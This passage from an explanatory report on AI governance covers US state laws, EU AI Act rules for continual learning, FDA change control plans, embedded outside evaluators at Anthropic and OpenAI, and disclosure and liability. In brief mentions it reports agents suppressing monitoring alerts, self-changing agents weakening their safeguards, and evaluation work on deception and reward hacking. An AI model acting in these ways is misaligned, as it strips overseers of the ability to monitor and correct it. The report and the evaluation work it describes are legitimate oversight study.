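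New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, cuts the time for reporting an incident to 72 hours, and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. Without an audit, outsiders have only the company's word that it followed the plan it wrote. An auditor may find that the company skipped a promised test, but will have more trouble judging a plan that omits a test because nobody knows how to write it. All three state laws mainly address the worry about losing control, and do almost nothing for a person who wants to know how a model reached a conclusion about her.

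Using computing power to decide which models to regulate has a weakness when models keep learning. The lawyer's column in Mint points out that a small model could become much more capable in use while staying below any threshold. A model that took 10²³ operations to train and used another 10²⁰ a day to learn from its work would take about 270 years to reach the EU's threshold, however capable it became.

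### Changes planned in advance

The AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means that the Act covers systems with frozen weights as well as those that keep learning. *Article 43* requires a high-risk system that has passed its assessment to undergo another one after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

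As an exception for systems that keep learning, a change does not count as substantial if the supplier decided on it beforehand and described it in the technical documents for the first assessment. *Recital 128*, which explains the reasoning, adds that the planned changes must also have been assessed at that time. For most of the listed uses, including judging job applicants, the supplier does this assessment itself, because Article 43 lets it do so without an outside body.

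The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, has a more detailed scheme, under which a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the intended changes, explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, and weighs the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress gave the scheme a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI in December 2024.

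Suppose a program looks for pneumonia in adults' chest X-rays. The manufacturer plans to retrain it every three months on new X-rays from the hospitals that use it. It will release a new version only if, on a separate test set, that version catches at least 92 per cent of pneumonia cases and clears at least 88 per cent of healthy patients. This example assumes that European assessors and the FDA have both accepted the plan, and that the AI Act's rules for medical devices have come into force.

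| Change | New assessment under the AI Act? | New application to the FDA? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining, and the new version passes both tests | No | No |
| Planned retraining, but the manufacturer releases a version that catches only 89 per cent of cases | Very probably, since accuracy is one of the Act's requirements | Very probably, since the release breaks the plan |
| Retraining for a new type of scanner that the plan does not mention | Yes, if the change affects compliance with the Act | Yes, if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
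| The program starts to look for tumours too | Yes, because its purpose has changed | Yes, because its intended use has changed |

At four versions a year, the program may change dozens of times over its life without a new approval, as long as each change stays within the plan. This seems a reasonable answer to the problem that a test before release covers only one version. The approval now covers a procedure for producing models rather than a finished model, so a great deal depends on how good the procedure is.

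If the plan compared each version only with the previous one and allowed it to be up to one percentage point worse, the program could fall from 92 to 80 per cent over three years of quarterly updates and still pass every test. The fixed minimum in the example prevents this.

The labels can also be wrong. Article 15 requires suppliers of systems that keep learning to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. If the program misses 10 in every 100 pneumonia cases, and radiologists who have seen its results notice only 4 of those 10, the other 6 enter the hospital's records as healthy. The next version, trained on those records, then learns to miss similar patients. If the test set comes from the same records, the program will appear to catch 90 of 94 cases, or 96 per cent, when the true figure is 90 per cent. The remedy is to have radiologists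 label some X-rays without seeing the program's results.

### Where planning in advance breaks down

A plan covers one system, but hospitals connect several. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk from an operation. A second program uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise the alarm afterwards. The maker of the first program recalibrates it on newer patients, as its approved plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. Because the same score now means something slightly different, the alarm program may get worse, even though nobody has changed it and no change to any of the programs was substantial enough to require a new assessment.

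CERRE also sees a difficulty with general-purpose systems such as chatbots. Nobody has assessed them for one intended purpose, so there is no baseline for measuring a change. If a developer adds tools and planning to a chatbot, it might start doing high-risk work, such as ranking job applicants, without anyone having deployed it for that. CERRE thinks the Act's rule on changes of purpose suits such systems badly, because the rule depends on someone having decided on the new purpose. The worry about unchosen goals is therefore a direct problem for the law. So are changes like those in the experiments on self-changing agents, in which harmless-looking notes and tools weakened safeguards in ways that no plan would have listed.

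The AI Act does not cover weapons that serve only military purposes. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej argues that certifying a weapon means less once it keeps learning in battle, where the enemy can feed it misleading data through camouflage or electronic warfare. The manufacturer of a program that reads hospital X-rays can plan for new images fairly well, since patients are not trying to fool it. Areej admits that the autonomous drones reported in Ukraine were not known to adapt in this way, so this problem is still ahead.

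### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI, though no law required either promise. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord that commits them to external auditors, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the arrangement is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over it.

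Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems since October. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted material. These terms are better than the ones Anthropic first wanted. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies were seeking significant control over publication.

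Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its outside evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably that a bank does not choose its examiners. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it already runs a joint business. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory if they have other significant business with it.

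OpenAI's terms, announced on 16 November, are tighter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' controls. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. Its work bears on how training produces such behaviour, which the July investigation could not address. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the group's six-week review of the company's tests for deception and reward hacking. A fourth group, Goodfire, will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

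ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering evaluators source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on several grounds and chooses which of its staff Apollo may interview. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

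Apollo also cannot publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the findings. That right is useful because readers will at least know where the gaps are. But it is not employee-level access, and Mowshowitz is right that Altman has not yet kept his promise.

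### Whether telling people helps

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the best-known case against relying on disclosure in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argued that seeing inside a system is not enough to hold someone responsible for it, though people often assume it is. Information changes nothing if those who receive it have no power to act on it. A company can hide the important facts among many trivial ones. People may not understand what they see, and it may be out of date because the system has since changed.

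Article 13 could fail in all of these ways. A hospital that uses the fourth version of the X-ray program might receive 200 pages of instructions for an earlier version. A patient who managed to get hold of them would learn that the program misses 8 per cent of pneumonia cases, but not whether it had missed hers, and she might have no other hospital within reach.

Disclosure can help people who never read the documents, if somebody else checks them. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR found problems with the sample size, the questions and how they were framed. Very few members of the public could have spotted these problems, and METR could do so only because Anthropic had given it material to examine.

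Facts that a company discloses can also be used against it in court. On the day OpenAI announced its evaluators, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued it over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, grounds that are both much older than SB 53. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he describes as risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also says the company's lack of transparency hides the full extent of the violations.

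OpenAI answers that every major laboratory has the same problem and that it has been open about the attack. No court has yet decided who is right. The case suggests that openness can hurt a company, since publishing its failures supplies evidence against it. This is a reason to make disclosure compulsory, so that companies do not gain by keeping quiet.

Manufacturers can also be held liable for systems that nobody understands. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes them bear more of the legal risk when a system is opaque. If a patient makes a plausible claim that the X-ray program harmed her, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume the program is defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if she shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively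 hard to prove.

The directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release, and a manufacturer remains liable for defects that come from updates it controls. The column in Mint proposes nearly the opposite for models that learn in use. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive the learning, but their liability would then end "at the meter", as an electricity company's does. The law firm or hospital that taught the model would be strictly liable for any harm, however careful it had been.

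This is partly reasonable, because the hospital chooses what the model learns from and the developer may never see it. The comparison with electricity is less convincing. An electrician can inspect the wiring on the household's side of the meter, but a hospital cannot read the weights that its own records have changed. It also could not easily prove that a safeguard failed because the developer built it badly rather than because of something the model learned later. A hospital that must pay either way would have good reason to buy a model with frozen weights.
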